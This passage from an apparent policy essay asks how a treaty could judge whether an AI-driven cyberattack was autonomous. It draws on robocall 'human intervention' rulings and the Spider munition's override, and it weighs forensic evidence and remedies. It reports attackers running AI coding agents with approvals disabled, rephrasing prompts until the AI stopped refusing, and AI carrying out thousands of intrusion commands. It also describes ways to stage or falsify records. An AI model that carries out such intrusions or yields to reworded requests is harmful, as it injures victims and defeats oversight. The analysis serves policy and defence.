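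The judge cited similar rulings, including one in which an employee had clicked on a number in a database and another in which someone had pressed "accept" to send a text. He distinguished these from a New York case in which the court had counted a different LiveVox product as an autodialler. That product held more than three million numbers and called several debtors at once, although the people called would notice little difference between the two products.

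The judge did let Pozo continue with another claim, under a law against harassing debtors, because it depended on what the calls were like, regardless of how Stellar had dialled them.

Stellar's clickers could at least choose when to launch a call, because a dashboard showed them whether a closer was free. The clickers in a later case, *Collins v. National Student Loan Program*, had even less choice. Maurice Collins, who received 206 calls in ten months, argued that the clicks were not "meaningful" because a clicker couldn't choose a number, decline it or skip it. The court in New Jersey acknowledged that the intervention might be minimal, but ruled in December 2018 that it was enough, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *District of New Jersey grants summary judgment in favor of defendant* (2019). The defendant won even though the clicks were, by almost any standard, token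 approvals.

By 2020 another court had cited an "overwhelming" weight of authority that point-and-click systems fell outside the definition, as reported in *Call equipment that requires human intervention is not an ATDS* (2020).

The Supreme Court changed the question in April 2021, in *Facebook v. Duguid*, a case about unwanted text messages. Duguid argued that the definition of an autodialler covered any equipment that could store numbers and dial them. The justices thought this would include virtually every modern mobile phone (Nixon Peabody, 2021). Duguid suggested avoiding that result by separating automated from manual dialling, but the Court refused to take on "such a difficult line-drawing exercise around how much automation is too much", and observed that all devices need some human intervention.

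Instead, the justices ruled unanimously that the equipment must use a random or sequential number generator, which Shanor calls obsolescent in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*. That requirement is easier to check than whether a click was meaningful, but a company that calls people from an ordinary customer list doesn't need such a generator. A treaty drafter who replaced "without humans" with a technical feature of today's AI agents could write a clause that soon covers almost nothing.

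Human intervention remained a useful defence even after *Duguid*. Troutman Pepper's *Human Intervention Still Answers the Call* (2021) reports a win that December for a company that had used a text-messaging app. In January 2026, a debt collector won *Wofford v. Portfolio Recovery Associates* in a federal court in California, partly because a person had to launch every call by hand.

Gail Wofford, who had received hundreds of calls, lost mainly for lack of evidence. She had no lawyer, and Troutman, in *NICE WIN!*, notes that no expert had examined the dialling system. A LiveVox executive described how it worked, while Wofford offered only web pages about the company's other products. Pozo had hired an expert, but the judge in his case found no sign that the expert had examined the system. In both cases the other side controlled the best evidence of what the humans did, as the attacker usually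 does after a cyberattack.

The judge in Wofford's case compared the system to a car that could do 120 miles an hour until its maker fitted a device limiting it to 60. She wrote that the car cannot go faster than 60. The comparison suits a phone system that the customer can't alter. The judge in *Pozo* imagined a team of programmers rewriting large parts of the software to get rid of the clickers, whereas the operator of an AI agent may need only to change a setting.

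### A landmine with a switch

A weapon called Spider had a setting like that. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The United States did not join, but the Pentagon spent hundreds of millions of dollars looking for alternatives to antipersonnel mines. One was Spider, a set of up to 84 munitions that spread tripwires over an area. When somebody touched a wire, a soldier at a control unit decided whether to fire.

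Human Rights Watch's *Back in Business* (2005) drew attention to the "battlefield override", which removed the soldier from that decision. With the override on, the person who touched the wire set off the munition, as with an ordinary mine, though the soldier could take back control at any time. The Pentagon had told Congress in 2001 that military chiefs considered the system inadequate without this feature, partly because of electronic countermeasures. Presumably they feared that an enemy could make the field useless by jamming the radio link.

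Human Rights Watch argued that the override made Spider the kind of mine the treaty bans. Scott Stedjan, who coordinated the US campaign against landmines, called it "another conventional landmine with a switch" in The American Prospect's *Along Came Spider* (2006). Because of the override, according to Human Rights Watch (2006), Congress ordered the Army to study the possible indiscriminate effects of such weapons before deciding on production. In July 2006, before Congress had received the study, the Pentagon announced a $31 million contract for initial production without mentioning the override.

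By 2010 Spider could no longer "engage targets autonomously", according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. The Army evidently valued that capability, since it had begun a programme in the 2008 financial year to make up for the loss. Even without it, soldiers using Spider achieved lethal effects in 15 of 16 test missions in May 2010.

The soldier operating Spider had a much larger role than a call-centre clicker, because the soldier could decide not to fire. But Spider differs from a landmine only as long as the human stays in the loop, as C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018) points out. The policy requiring this can also change. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reversed a ban on using antipersonnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow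 use of controversial weapon*.

Campaigners judged Spider by everything it could do, including in a mode that soldiers might never have used, while the judges in the dialling cases considered only the version of the product that had made the calls. The campaigners' approach suits a capability trigger, but an event trigger requires a record of how the operator set the switch during the attack.

### What the records can show

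Investigators sometimes find that record. The Chinese-speaking hacker whose files Unit 42 studied had configured four AI coding tools to act without asking his permission, including one with its approval mode set to "yolo". These settings are good evidence that he wasn't approving individual steps in those tools, though he could still have been giving orders.

The breach of the Mexican agencies left a much fuller record of the attacker's orders. According to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1*, Gambit counted 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that the AI carried out over 34 sessions. If each prompt and each command counts as one step, the attacker took 17 percent of the steps.

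Even this count depends on how the attacker wrote his prompts. Hackread reports that he rephrased them when the AI refused, so some probably repeated an earlier request. If he had obtained the same 5,317 commands with 590 longer prompts, the automated share would have been 90 percent instead of 83. Accounts also differ on how many people took part. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* describes a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI* describes a small group.

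According to Check Point, Gambit learned what had happened only after recovering material from servers the attacker controlled. Investigators can't count on finding such servers, and every other source of evidence leaves out part of what the humans did.

**The AI provider's logs** are the hardest for an operator to alter. The hacker Unit 42 investigated had limited the responses that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, stored on his machine, and the team found no Codex chats there, but that setting didn't affect the records in OpenAI's safety systems. But a provider sees only the work that passes through its models, and the attacker in Mexico used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) warn that if attackers keep spreading their work across models and companies, no single observer will have enough data even to detect an attack reliably. The provider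 may also be the developer with the most to lose from a halt, so an investigator would want the logs, not just the company's summary of them.

The speed of an intrusion campaign can disprove a claim of careful review. An operator who says he checked 400 break-ins in an hour had an average of nine seconds for each. But speed can't show whether he chose the 400 victims the day before. An operator could also slow the agent to a human pace, although he would lose much of the advantage of using it.

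**A seized or exposed server** can hold the operator's instructions as well as the agent's actions. But the absence of an instruction is hard to interpret, because some of the operator's messages may be missing. The hacker Unit 42 described had deleted a file listing victims of another part of his campaign. An operator can also plant evidence, because he controls the server. He could add false approvals to prevent a halt. To cause one, he could remove real instructions and leave the server open for researchers to find.

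**The victim's records** may show that an AI was at work, since Matthews reports that autonomous tools often leave recognisable traces. But, as with Hugging Face's log, they can't show whether a person was directing the AI.

If the model runs on the operator's own machines, no provider has logs. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an attack of this kind as beyond the reach of any model provider or cloud host. Investigators have no independent copy of the prompts and no account or payment details. The operator can edit every timestamp on his side, and investigators may not even learn which model he used. Unless he makes a mistake, they have only the victims' records. If they do identify the model, it may be easier to test, because anyone can download an open model, whereas a company may have withdrawn or changed a closed one.

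### Three remedies

A clause against sham involvement would require officials to disregard human acts that made no real difference to the attack. It could be modeled on the British privacy regulator's rule against token gestures. Under such a clause, officials would have disregarded the clicks in *Collins*.

The drafter should base the clause on the effect of the act, because its purpose is too hard to prove. An operator may click partly to avoid a halt and partly because he is nervous about getting caught, and he is unlikely to tell investigators why. The clause should also apply in the other direction, so that officials count hidden human help. This would be easy to add, but it would not give officials any new evidence.

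A presumption of autonomy would address the lack of evidence. Once investigators showed that an AI carried out the break-in, the attack would count as autonomous unless records showed that people played a real part. A rule like this would have helped Wofford by requiring the debt collector to prove that its clickers mattered. Late claims of human control would also fail without records to support them.

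In a dialling case, the company that has the records is in court and has a reason to produce them, because it wants to win. A hacker won't appear to defend himself, and AI developers would bear the consequences of his silence. The presumption would also make it easy to stage an autonomous intrusion, because someone who wanted a halt could steer an agent by hand and then delete the logs.

False triggers could be common even without staging. Suppose people steered nine out of ten of the AI intrusions that leave no usable records. Since one trigger is enough to start a halt, the first such intrusion would start it, with a 90 percent chance that the trigger was false. A narrower presumption seems more reasonable, one that applies only when a developer or government refuses to hand over relevant records it has, and not when the records are missing.

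The third remedy is for independent evaluators to re-run the attacker's software on a copy of the victim's network and apply the human-removal test. Token clicks, pasted commands and invented decisions would not change the result.

A re-run could also expose a staged attack, because an agent that people had secretly steered would probably fail without them. Twenty failures in a row would imply a success rate of no more than about 14 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That would be good evidence of hidden help in an attack on one carefully chosen company, but weak evidence in an attack on a thousand websites, because an agent that succeeds 14 percent of the time would still break into about 140 of them.

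Operators could try to sabotage a re-run by building software that stops working without them, such as software that requires a password from them at every stage. Evaluators would need permission to remove such obstacles, but they must not add any skill the agent lacked. For example, they could delete a request for approval, but not tell the agent which machine to try next. A re-run also can't establish who chose the victim, so investigators would still need to see the instructions the operator gave the agent.

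The hardest part is getting the materials. In several of the 2026 cases, researchers obtained the software only because hackers, or their agents, had left servers exposed. Researchers would also need the original model, with the safeguards it had on the day of the attack, and a developer facing a halt might not want to provide it. A treaty could require developers to keep old versions of their models and give evaluators access to them, and apply the narrower presumption to any developer that refused.
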